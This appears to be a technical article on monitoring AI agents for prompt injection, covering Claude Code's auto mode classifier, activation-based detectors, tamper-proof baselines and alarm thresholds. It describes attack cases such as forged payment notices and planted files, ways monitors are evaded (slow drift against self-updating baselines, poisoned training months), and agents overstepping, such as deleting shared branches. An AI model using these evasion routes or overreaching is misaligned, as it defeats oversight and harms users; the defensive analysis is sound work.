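| Tool calls | What the agent is about to do | By getting the agent to copy text into them |
| Tool results | Where a name or number came from | By writing the email or web page that the tool returns |
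| Agent's reasoning and replies | Whether the agent noticed or doubted anything | By giving the agent a story that it then repeats |
| Internal activity | What the model registered and which text affected it | Indirectly, through the text the model reads |

The hardest decision is whether to show the monitor tool results. If an assistant is about to pay a supplier, the tool results would show the monitor that the account number came from this morning's email and not from the company's records, but they would also expose it to the email's explanation of why the number had changed. Developers could avoid some of that exposure by having ordinary software report only where the number came from.

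The agent's reasoning poses a similar problem. Jia and colleagues found that a capable monitor can learn a lot from this reasoning about whether an attack will succeed. But an agent that believes a false story will also argue for that story.

### Who judges

Fixed rules come closest to Anderson's requirements. People can read them, test them and predict what they will do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a rule that denies an action blocks it in every mode, including the one that bypasses permission prompts.

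Many sensible precautions don't fit into such rules. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions in CLAUDE.md, a file in which developers tell Claude Code in plain language how to behave. An automated method estimated that built-in controls could cover 16.6% of these instructions, but human annotators' labels suggested that the true share was much lower. Following "Never commit secrets", for example, depends on what a file contains, which permission patterns don't inspect. Rules that match a command's wording can also miss the same command written differently, according to Anthropic's documentation.

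A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort text or actions into harmless and harmful. It can run quickly and with little compute, but it may not have learned what its developers intended. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, cite work by Fomin which found that some of these classifiers had partly learned to recognise which dataset an example came from, and did substantially worse on datasets left out of their training. Another study they cite traced a nearly perfect AUROC to shortcuts such as the length and position of the text.

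A general language model can compare an action with what the user asked for and apply a policy written in ordinary English, so it can handle cases that nobody wrote a rule for. But it is slower and more expensive than fixed rules, attackers can try to persuade it, and it may make the same mistakes as the agent. Developers often combine the two, using rules for the clear cases and the model for the rest.

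### How auto mode works

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve most commands and file changes. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts and stopped paying close attention. Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with automatic checks. Anthropic introduced it as a research preview in March 2026 (*Auto mode for Claude Code*).

Auto mode addresses other threats besides prompt injection. Anthropic tuned it mainly to catch agents that exceed their instructions while trying to help, or that misjudge the effect of an action, because Anthropic had examples of both. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a code repository, and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server.

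In the version that Anthropic described in March, an action went through these steps:

1. Fixed rules allowed actions that only read or search, as well as edits to files inside the project, which developers can review later. A user's own permissions also applied, except for broad ones that would have let the agent run any code.
2. Everything else went to what Anthropic calls the transcript classifier, which was a general language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with instructions for judging actions. It first gave a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, and its instructions told it to block when in doubt.
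3. If that answer was to block, the same model considered the same material again, this time with step-by-step reasoning, and made the final decision.
4. After an allowed action ran, a separate probe scanned the result for signs of prompt injection before the agent read it. If it found any, it added a warning to the agent's context.

The classifier's instructions are to judge an action by what it would do, however the agent has written it. If the agent saves a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier must assess the program. It must also interpret permission strictly, so a request to tidy up doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order.

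The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose so that the agent couldn't argue for its own actions, for instance by claiming the user had already approved them. It also removed tool results, because hostile text enters through them. If a planted file tells the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier never reads the file, but it can still detect that the user didn't ask for this.

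Anthropic also found that adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching actions that exceeded the user's instructions. The classifier missed even fewer of these actions when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked things the user had plainly requested.

Removing tool results can leave the classifier unable to tell a legitimate action from a manipulated one. Suppose the same design guards the email assistant from earlier. The user asks the assistant to pay an invoice, and it proposes a transfer to a particular account. The classifier can't tell whether the account number came from the supplier's records or from a forged notice. It might block both legitimate and fraudulent transfers because the user never named an account, or allow both because the user asked for the invoice to be paid. To tell them apart, it needs a trusted record of the supplier's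 account.

### When one agent hands work to another

Claude Code can divide a task by starting another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally appear, so a classifier that monitored only the subagent would treat them as authorised, even if the first agent had invented them or taken them from a web page. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison, and can refuse the task.

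The classifier reviews everything the subagent did when it finishes, because the subagent may have read an injection along the way. If the classifier finds a problem at this stage, it only attaches a warning to the results. The probe on tool results also only adds a warning. Both detect problems from outside the agent but rely on the agent to respond sensibly, so an agent that ignores the warning can still be misled. If the agent then attempts a harmful action, the classifier can still stop it, unless a fixed rule lets the action through.

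### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions:

| Test set and type of error | Actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents: harmless actions blocked | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions: dangerous actions missed | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks: dangerous actions missed | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

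The second stage reviews only what the first stage flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't recover an attack that the first stage missed. If m is the first stage's miss rate, and c is the share of its correct flags that the second stage overturns, then

miss rate of both stages = m + (1 − m) × c

For the leaks, 0.057 = 0.018 + 0.982c, where c is the share of correct flags that the second stage overturned, so c is about 4%. For the overeager actions, it is about 11%. The second stage also overturned about 95% of the false alarms, which lowered the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 10,000 harmless actions, that means 40 interruptions instead of 850.

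The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions. If nine were missed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

None of the three sets directly measures how well auto mode protects a manipulated agent. The first consists of ordinary work, and in the second, agents went too far on their own initiative. The synthetic leaks are the closest, because an attacker may well want an agent to send data out, but Anthropic generated these actions rather than obtaining them by deceiving an agent. They also cover only one kind of harm, so we can infer little from their 5.7% miss rate about how often the classifier would miss a fraudulent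 payment or a deletion that the agent had come to believe the user wanted.

### Changes since the launch

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's subscription plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent manual, reports that auto mode later became the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

Anthropic now also gives the classifier a report of whether the destination is public or private before the agent publishes code, and the current state of the repository before the agent runs a command that could discard unsaved work. These additions restore some of the information the classifier lost when Anthropic removed tool results, without showing it text written by strangers. The classifier should also refuse certain actions, including data leaks, even if the user asks for them.

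Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, has since tested the classifier adversarially. It inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which then strengthened the classifier. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use.

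Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested complete agents against 72 injection scenarios, running each one ten times. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is very little evidence of how well auto mode's monitor works, because the average success rate without it was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720.

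The same evaluation is more informative about a competing monitor, the Auto-review mode in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, a fall of about 69%. Anthropic commissioned the test. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the results may not describe the current product.

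To prevent tampering, as Anderson requires, auto mode ignores any auto mode settings stored inside a project, since a project downloaded from a stranger could otherwise set its own permissions. However, according to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier reads the same CLAUDE.md instructions as the agent, so somebody who can edit that file may be able to influence both.

The classifier also doesn't check every action. By default, it still skips those that a user's narrow permissions allow, and an allowed command can include a destructive option that the user didn't foresee. An optional setting sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, which adds some delay. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action. Garfinkel and Rosenblum found that older monitors often let activity continue unchecked when they crashed, and this default denial avoids that weakness.

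The classifier can't be tested completely. An organisation that needs certainty about a particular action has to forbid it with a fixed rule that applies before the classifier runs.

### Reading attention and activations

A monitor can also read the internal state of the agent's model while the agent is running. This resembles Garfinkel and Rosenblum's inspection of a virtual machine, where the monitor reads the system's state directly instead of relying on the system to report it.

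One source of information is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text. As the model processes token i, it gives each available token j a weight:

weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers that the model computes from the two tokens, and the sum runs over all available tokens. The weights add up to 1, so more attention to a stranger's email leaves less for everything else, including the user's request. A model calculates many sets of weights at once, in components called attention heads. Other detectors use the model's activations.

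Gupta and Tembey, who work at the security company Operant AI, compared five such detectors on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it:

- *PIShield* reads the activations at the end of the prompt. Its training consists of telling clean prompts from injected ones.
- *J-Lens* translates activations into words that the model might be about to use, and a classifier then looks for concepts related to attacks.
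- *Attention Tracker* measures how far attention has shifted away from the trusted instruction.
- *Role Confusion* measures whether the model represents outside text as if it were a system message, which carries more authority.
- The *exposure probe* reads activations just before the model replies, to judge whether it has encountered an injection.

Each model received 2,000 prompts with attacks and 1,000 harmless ones in the same format. Gupta and Tembey then calculated separate AUROCs for the attacks that the model followed and those it didn't:

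| Detector | Qwen: followed | Qwen: not followed | Gemma: followed | Gemma: not followed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Role Confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens detected failed attacks better than successful ones, while the other three did the reverse. A plausible reason is that a blatant attack is easy for the model to recognise and refuse, while a subtler one may leave less trace of recognition and affect the reply more.

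An overall score hides this difference. On Gemma, PIShield scored 0.935 across all attacks and Attention Tracker only 0.707, mainly because about 72% of the attacks had failed. Someone choosing a detector by that score would pick PIShield, even though it was worse at finding the attacks that did harm.

Other results from 2026 support this. Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a system by Qin and colleagues, in which an injection detector separated attacks from harmless prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. The same detector reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed, whereas one trained for that purpose averaged 0.953. In the study that introduced the exposure probe, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action in 47.0% of 634 turns in which it had read an injection and the probe had flagged it.

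The comparison between detectors has several limitations. The prompts clearly separated the trusted task from the outside text, which real agents' contexts may not do. The attacks that worked may also have differed from the rest in length or wording, and the detectors could have responded to those differences. No attacker in the experiment tried to deceive the detectors.

AttnLocate, developed by Gao and colleagues, tries to find the exact passage that led the agent to make a tool call. It averages the attention weights across heads, gives most weight to layers about two thirds of the way through the model, and keeps only the attention from the tool call to outside material. A small neural network then marks the passage that appears to have guided the call, and a fixed policy checks who supplied the passage and whether that source has the authority to cause such an action.

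In Gao and colleagues' tests on small open models, AttnLocate had an average AUROC of 0.956 and caught 93.4% of successful attacks, with a false-positive rate of 6.7%. Its true-positive rate fell from 97% on the shortest contexts to 86% on those above 2,048 tokens, and agents doing long tasks can accumulate far more text than that. When they trained it on one model and used it on others without retraining, its AUROC ranged from 0.86 to 0.92.

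The final policy would matter most for the forged bank notice. An assistant that copies an account number from an email will probably attend to that email whether or not the notice is genuine. Attention can help show where the number came from, but deciding whether that sender may change it requires other information.

All these detectors need white-box access, which means access to the model's internal calculations. An organisation that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but one that uses a commercial model over the internet generally receives only the output. The commercial model's developer can run such detectors for its customers, and Gao and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as a model with safeguards that read activations.

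### Why the monitor's mistakes should differ from the agent's

Suppose again that 1,000 attacks reach an agent and that it follows 50. Two outside monitors each miss 100 of the 1,000 attacks, so both have a true-positive rate of 90%. The first makes its mistakes independently of the agent, while the second shares many of the agent's blind spots:

| Monitor | Missed among the 50 followed | Missed among the other 950 | Missed in total |
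|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent | 5 (10%) | 95 (10%) | 100 (10%) |
| Shares blind spots | 30 (60%) | 70 (7%) | 100 (10%) |

If both monitors block whatever they flag, the first lets 5 harmful attacks through and the second lets 30 through, although their overall detection rates are identical. The harm that remains depends on a different quantity:

share of attacks that do harm = P(agent follows) × P(monitor misses, given that the agent follows)

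This is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% for the first monitor and 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% for the second. Multiplying the agent's failure rate by the monitor's overall miss rate gives the right answer only if the agent's and the monitor's mistakes are independent.

One of Anthropic's experiments makes it possible to measure such an overlap, although between auto mode and people. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and each of them met one dangerous command among the usual permission prompts. The testers refused it in 143 cases, while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937. Auto mode therefore missed 116, and the testers caught only 6 of those. If the two sets of mistakes had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. Some commands evidently looked harmless to both. (The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less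 careful than usual.)

Two language models may overlap more or less than this, depending on how they were trained and what they read. Reviewing an action in a fresh conversation removes the leniency that models show towards their own work, but a second copy of the agent's model will still lack any knowledge the first lacked. It may help to use a model from another developer, or to give the monitor different evidence, as auto mode does by leaving out the text that could have misled the agent.

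To find out how much the monitor's mistakes overlap with the agent's, a tester has to run the monitor on attacks that the agent followed. A strong agent follows few attacks, but a fairly small number can be useful. If the monitor misses 5 of 50 such attacks, the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 4% to 21%. If it misses 30, the interval is about 46% to 72%.

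## Setting a baseline the agent cannot alter

An outside monitor needs a baseline, which is a record of permitted or normal behaviour to compare with the agent's. Before the email assistant pays an invoice, the monitor might use such records to check that the user asked for a payment, that nobody has edited the assistant's instructions since the last review, and that the payment resembles earlier ones. The agent must not be able to alter these records or the monitor's other settings.

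A *declared* baseline sets out what the agent may do. An *integrity* baseline records what its instructions and protected memory should contain, and a *statistical* baseline describes how it behaves in healthy runs. They catch different attacks:

| Baseline | How the monitor checks it | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | Compares each action with the user's request, permissions and policy | Actions that nobody authorised | Harm done through permitted actions |
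| Integrity | Compares a fingerprint of the current text with a stored one | Edits to instructions, tool descriptions or fixed memory entries | Lies in new material, such as today's email |
| Statistical | Measures how far a run departs from healthy runs | Odd behaviour that no rule anticipated | Harm that resembles normal work |

### What the agent may do

People write the declared baseline, so it can be ready before the agent's first run. Ordinary software saves the user's request when it arrives, before the agent has read anything from a stranger, and combines it with the organisation's permissions and policy. If the user asks for a delivery date, the result might allow the agent to search and read email but not to send any. The monitor then checks each tool call against the baseline and refuses any that it doesn't allow.

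Security specialists call this refusal default-deny. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that specialists at Amazon Web Services and the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, consider default-deny on tool calls the most critical design pattern for securing agents. It works even before there is enough data for a statistical baseline.

Where fixed rules fall short, a language model can make the comparison. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall, gives a model the user's request and the agent's actions so far, and the model judges whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user didn't set. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports that it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on recorded AgentDojo runs without training on that benchmark. AgentDojo suits this check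 because its attackers usually want something unrelated to the user's task. The check is less suited to a thief who sends a forged bank notice, because the thief wants the assistant to pay the invoice, as the user asked.

Narrower permissions leave less room for harm through permitted actions, but they also stop more legitimate work.

The monitor also relies on the records of what people authorised. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) cites results for PPMF, a gate that allows a tool call only if records of where the request came from show that someone authorised it. In its evaluation, the gate blocked every unauthorised call while those records were intact. When 10% of the confirmation records were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

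### Whether anyone has changed the agent's instructions or memory

An integrity baseline relies on a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a fingerprint of 256 bits. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different text that shares it. Once a reviewer has approved the agent's instructions, software computes and stores

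approved fingerprint = SHA-256(approved text)

Before each run, the monitor computes the fingerprint of the text the agent is about to load and compares it with the approved fingerprint. If they differ, the text has changed, and the monitor can stop the run. The check doesn't depend on the wording of the change, so it detects a subtle edit as easily as a blatant one. But it also flags every legitimate edit until a reviewer approves a new fingerprint, and it can't detect an attacker's instruction that was already in the text when the reviewer approved it.

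This method works for text that should stay the same, but an assistant that remembers suppliers' preferences has to write to its memory. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that handles both cases. It comes from OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software security risks. The tool uses SHA-256 for memory entries that should never change and scans other reads and writes for signs of planted instructions, leaked secrets, tampering with protected entries and unusual size. It also takes snapshots of the memory so that an operator can restore an earlier version.

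In its 55-case test, the tool caught 37 of 40 attacks (92.5%) and flagged none of 15 harmless samples. Fifteen samples are too few to show reliably how often the tool would interrupt ordinary work, since even a true false-positive rate of 18% would produce no alarms about 5% of the time. Two of the missed attacks were secret keys that didn't quite match the expected format, and the third was an entry just below the size limit. A separate check for tenfold growth would have caught that entry in real use, according to Help Net Security, but the test started every case with an empty history, so the check had nothing to compare it with.

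That design also does not cover attacks that unfold over several sessions. Chu describes how a document that an agent reads during a routine web search can plant a false memory and influence an unrelated session weeks later, with no detectable anomaly at either point. The fingerprints of the fixed entries would still match, because the agent added the false memory through its normal route. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which covers work up to April 2026, tests attacks that build up across sessions.

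Servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections, may behave well at first and then gradually change their descriptions or behaviour. A fingerprint of a tool's description would reveal a change to the description, but not a change in behaviour if the description stayed the same. *MCPShield* (2026) therefore has a language model compare later calls with an early baseline window and rate the drift from 1 to 5. The model's instructions reserve high scores for behaviour that contradicts the tool's description or has risky side effects, because harmless servers also add tools and contact new websites.

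### From Unix programs to agents

Statistical baselines long predate AI agents. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) proposed that security software could find intruders by comparing activity on a computer with profiles of normal use. An intruder who had stolen a password would probably behave differently from the account's owner. Many later systems adjusted each profile gradually as the user's habits changed and flagged only abrupt departures.

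Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, profiled programs instead of people. They chose programs with wide access to the computer, which are dangerous if an intruder controls them but do a limited range of things. They recorded each program's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system, such as to open or read a file. Their software moved a short window along the record and stored in a database which calls came one place after each call, two places after it, and so on. It then counted the combinations in a new run that were missing from the database.

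The same method works on an agent's tool calls. Suppose that a healthy run of the email assistant consists of *search, open, open, reply*, and that the database covers the next two places after each call:

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| search | open | open |
| open | open or reply | reply |

A new run, *search, open, forward, reply*, contains five pairs of calls within that distance. The database has *search* followed by *open*, and *open* followed two places later by *reply*. It lacks the three pairs that include *forward*, so the mismatch rate is 3/5, or 60%. But if healthy runs also include the sequence *search, open, pay*, then a run that uses the same sequence to pay a thief produces no mismatches, because the method ignores the details of each call.

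To profile sendmail, a program that delivers email, Forrest and colleagues sent 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as they could think of. These produced more than 1.5 million system calls but a database of only about 1,500 entries. They then ran attacks and counted mismatches, with the following results for a window of 11 calls:

| Event | Share of mismatches |
|---|---:|
| Attack that could give a local user full control | 5.2% |
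| Attack through the system's error log (four runs) | 1.7–5.3% |
| Attack that could let a remote user alter some files | 0.3% |
| Two failed attacks | 0.6% and 2.7% |
| Email forwarding loop, an innocent mistake | 2.3% |

The innocent mistake departed further from normal than one of the successful attacks, so any limit on this percentage that flagged the attack would also flag the mistake. Forrest and colleagues also expected their method to miss intruders who used somebody else's account, and attacks that exploit a brief gap in timing while the program behaves normally. Later researchers criticised the method for its false alarms and showed that an intruder could make an attack resemble a normal sequence.

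An agent is harder to profile than sendmail. Forrest and colleagues expected short sequences of system calls to be regular because a program's code is fixed and makes those calls at fixed places. A language model chooses each tool call as it goes, and its users may ask for something new every day.

### How statistical baselines performed in 2026

Yin's experiments show how much this variety matters. Yin tried to detect prompt injection by measuring how far a model's output departed from a baseline. A detector with a single baseline for everything had an AUROC of 0.82 on held-out test data, but it flagged 92% of harmless cases when the inputs were realistically varied. When Yin compared each response only with earlier responses to the same test prompt, or probe, the false-positive rate fell to 30% and the detector still caught every strong attack.

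The remaining 30% would overwhelm an analyst with false alarms if attacks were rare. The improvement also depended on having earlier responses to the same prompt, but real users seldom repeat a prompt exactly. An organisation could instead keep a separate baseline for each type of task, such as paying invoices or arranging meetings, though Yin didn't test this.

Better features helped with only some attacks. When Yin used a small language model to compare the meaning of responses, the detector caught 75% of weak attacks without raising more false alarms. Whichever features it used, it caught 60% of attacks in which the model carried out the planted instruction but left no trace in its output. Yin calls the empirical part of the work intentionally modest, but very high false-positive rates are not unusual for such detectors. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026)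 cites one that was trained on 35,000 synthetic runs and flagged 66.7% of harmless data.

Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, worked with actions as well as text. The study covers 2,823 agent runs and looks for failures of any kind, such as endless loops, made-up results and wrong arithmetic, most of which involve no attacker. One monitor learned from healthy runs to predict the next step from telemetry, meaning a running record of what the agent wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. An alternative used fixed checks. One recomputed the total in the agent's answer from the results that its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. On the same runs, at the agent's normal settings, they compared as follows:

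| Detector | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned telemetry monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 (17%) |
| Recomputed totals | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputed totals and required calls | 96% | 0 of 63 |

The fixed checks belong to a declared baseline, since a person had to specify what a correct run must contain. Dubey wrote them after looking at failures in these runs, so a later set of 120 runs gives a fairer test. In that set, the recomputed totals caught 54% of failures, or 93% when combined with the check for required calls, and flagged none of 64 healthy runs. An organisation can use this approach only for tasks with a known structure, because nobody can list the required calls for an unanticipated request.

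The learned monitor also did not transfer to an agent based on a different model. Dubey fitted it to healthy runs of an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, then applied it to an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B that did the same tasks with the same tools. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, and it flagged 75% of healthy runs. After Dubey refitted it to the Llama agent's healthy runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. A company that changes its agent's model therefore needs a new statistical baseline, even if the tasks and tools stay the same.

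### How to build and protect the baseline

1. **Collect runs.** The AWS and SANS guidance advises at least 30 days of data before anyone tunes detection rules, starting with the highest-risk agents. A month will usually include regular jobs such as payroll, but not an annual audit. Scripted runs can fill some of the gaps. Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, collected normal behaviour both from scripted tests and from live use.
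2. **Choose features.** Use things that ordinary software can count from its own records, such as which tools the agent called, how much data it sent out and how many recipients it had never contacted before. Leave out the agent's own description of its work.
3. **Fit the baseline.** Calculate the normal range for each type of task, then set the alarm limit using healthy runs that played no part in that calculation. Dubey takes the highest score that each of these runs reached and puts the limit where only a chosen share of them would exceed it.
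4. **Freeze it.** Record the version of the model, the tools and the settings that the baseline describes, and store a fingerprint of the whole file.
5. **Store it outside the agent's credentials.** The account that the agent uses should be unable to write to the baseline, the program that checks it or the backups of either.
6. **Keep an append-only log.** Send every prompt, tool call and response to storage where software can add records but not change or delete them.
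7. **Update it through a reviewed step.** A person should compare the proposed baseline with both the current one and the original, find the reason for each change, and sign off before the new version takes effect. The agent may supply data for this review, but it shouldn't be able to approve the result.

Software can make tampering with the log visible by including each fingerprint in the next:

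fingerprint of record n = SHA-256(fingerprint of record n−1, followed by record n)

If someone alters record 40, its fingerprint and every later one change, so the latest fingerprint no longer matches the copy kept in a separate system. A matching fingerprint doesn't show whether a record was true when it was written, so the software that runs the tools should write the log rather than the agent.

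### Why the baseline should not follow the agent

It would be less work to let the baseline update itself, so that changes in the business stop causing alarms. An attacker can exploit this by changing the agent's behaviour slowly. Suppose that healthy runs contact 2 new recipients on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the monitor raises an alarm above 3 standard deviations. The limit is

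2 + 3 × 1 = 5

Now an attacker gets the assistant to copy a few more outsiders into its messages each week, so that the average rises by 0.5 a week. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the monitor checks the weekly average and that the standard deviation stays at 1:

| Week | New recipients per run | Limit with a frozen baseline | Limit if last week is the baseline |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
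| 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 7 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 26 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 |

With the frozen baseline, the monitor raises an alarm in week 7, when the average first exceeds 5 new recipients per run. If each week becomes the next week's baseline, the monitor limits only how much behaviour can change in a week, not the total change. The limit is then always 3 above last week's average, and the average never rises by more than 0.5 in a week. The monitor therefore raises no alarm even after half a year, when the assistant contacts 15 new recipients per run.

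A monitor can detect the same drift earlier by adding up small excesses, a method called CUSUM that dates from the 1950s. Each week it takes the distance from the frozen average in standard deviations, subtracts a small allowance for ordinary variation and adds the result to a running sum:

S(this week) = max(0, S(last week) + distance − allowance)

With an allowance of 0.5, the sum goes 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 5. If the alarm limit for the sum is 4, the alarm comes in week 5 instead of week 7.

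CUSUM still needs a fixed starting point. Dubey's learned monitor also used CUSUM, but it added up how surprising each step was given the steps before it. It missed slow changes of goal because each step was predictable from the last. A monitor that compares an agent with its own recent behaviour has the same weakness as the weekly baseline.

An attacker may also manipulate the inputs. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes an attacker who gradually introduces slanted jargon into conversations with a public-facing agent, so that later malicious requests in the same language seem normal. The paper recommends measuring how far current inputs have moved from a trusted "golden" reference set, which serves the same purpose as the frozen limit of 5.

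Freezing the baseline creates work. If the company takes on many new suppliers, the assistant will exceed the limit for a good reason and keep exceeding it until somebody approves an update. But the alarm prompts a person to find out why the number rose, which nobody would do if the baseline had adjusted itself.

### If the first month is already compromised

Freezing a baseline also preserves any attack that was under way while the organisation collected the data. The AWS and SANS guidance has the highest-risk agents running throughout those 30 days. Suppose that the company records 100 runs. In 90 of them the assistant behaves as before, with an average of 2 new recipients and a standard deviation of 1. In the other 10, an attacker has it contact 12 new recipients each time. Then

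average = (90 × 2 + 10 × 12)/100 = 3

The compromised runs lie so far from the rest that they raise the standard deviation to about 3.1 and the limit to about 12.4. The monitor will therefore not flag the attack that distorted it, since 12 is below the limit. With data from healthy runs alone, the limit would have been 5.

A reviewer who looks at the individual runs before freezing the baseline would probably notice ten that contacted 12 strangers. An attack that changed only the account number on a payment would be much harder to spot. Scripted runs in a closed test environment avoid the problem because no stranger can write anything the agent reads, but they may leave out some of the agent's real work. Comparing the live month with the scripted runs would at least show the reviewer where to look. During that month the organisation has to rely on its declared and integrity baselines, which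 need no behavioural data.

### New work, and harm that looks like work

A sensible-looking rule can flag a whole category of legitimate work. In July 2026, agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and passed themselves commands by writing them into datasets and reading them back. One developer responded with a rule that flags any computing step that uses a file the agent has just written. Ordinary data pipelines do this all the time, such as when they save cleaned data and read it back to check it. The rule stopped every harmless data-pipeline agent that the developer tested, and the developer had not yet found a fix. Testing a new rule on recorded healthy runs would reveal such a problem before the rule interrupts anyone's work.

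New tools cause trouble for detectors that learn from past runs. Abbasi and colleagues measured what they call tool coverage:

tool coverage = calls to tools seen in training / all calls

Abbasi and colleagues trained several detectors on labelled examples of healthy and hijacked runs, then lowered the coverage of the test runs. When coverage fell below about 50%, the detectors that had performed better did worse than the others. This was partly a technical problem, since the detectors had not learned how to respond to an unfamiliar tool, and hiding some tool names during training largely removed the reversal. Switching to a different benchmark hurt performance more. None of the detectors trained on *AgentDrift*, a collection of synthetic agent runs, did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52. One of them reached 0.996 when it was both trained and tested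 on AgentDojo.

AlignmentCheck scored 0.930 on the same benchmark, which suggests that comparing a run with the user's request works better on new tasks than comparing it with old runs. The contrast isn't exact, because AlignmentCheck uses a large language model and most of the trained detectors were simple. An organisation can track tool coverage and collect new healthy runs when coverage drops.

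An attack that stays close to the job is difficult for any statistical baseline. To check that its synthetic runs weren't too easy to classify, *AgentDrift* (2026) tried a deliberately crude detector on them. It used six surface features, including the length of the run and the number of suspicious words, and ignored the order of events:

| Type of run | Flagged |
|---|---:|
| Full hijack | 410 of 466 (88%) |
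| Delayed hijack | 31 of 134 (23%) |
| Partial hijack | 19 of 231 (8%) |
| Harmless | 63 of 600 (10.5%) |

The detector flagged partial hijacks slightly less often than harmless runs. A detector that accounted for order and meaning should do better, but it could still only catch hijacks that differ in some way from harmless runs.

The forged bank notice may leave no trace, since only the account number is wrong. Dubey concludes that no monitor can detect a wrong but well-formed value from telemetry alone, without an outside reference. For a payment, that reference can be the trusted record of suppliers' accounts. The record belongs in the declared baseline, and a person should change it only after phoning the supplier on a number the company already had.

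## Setting the alarm threshold and responding to alarms

Once a monitor can compare an agent's actions with a baseline, its operators have to decide how suspicious an action must look to trigger an alarm, and how to respond to an alarm. Both decisions depend on how rare attacks are, because when nearly everything a monitor checks is harmless, even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms.

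### Why most alarms can be false

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) uses a medical test to illustrate the problem. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive by mistake far outnumber the sick. Most people forget how rare the disease is when they estimate this chance, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

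The same reasoning applies to a monitor. Let π be the share of actions that are dangerous, TPR the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate. Of all actions, a share π × TPR are dangerous and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are harmless and flagged. Therefore

share of alarms that are real = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

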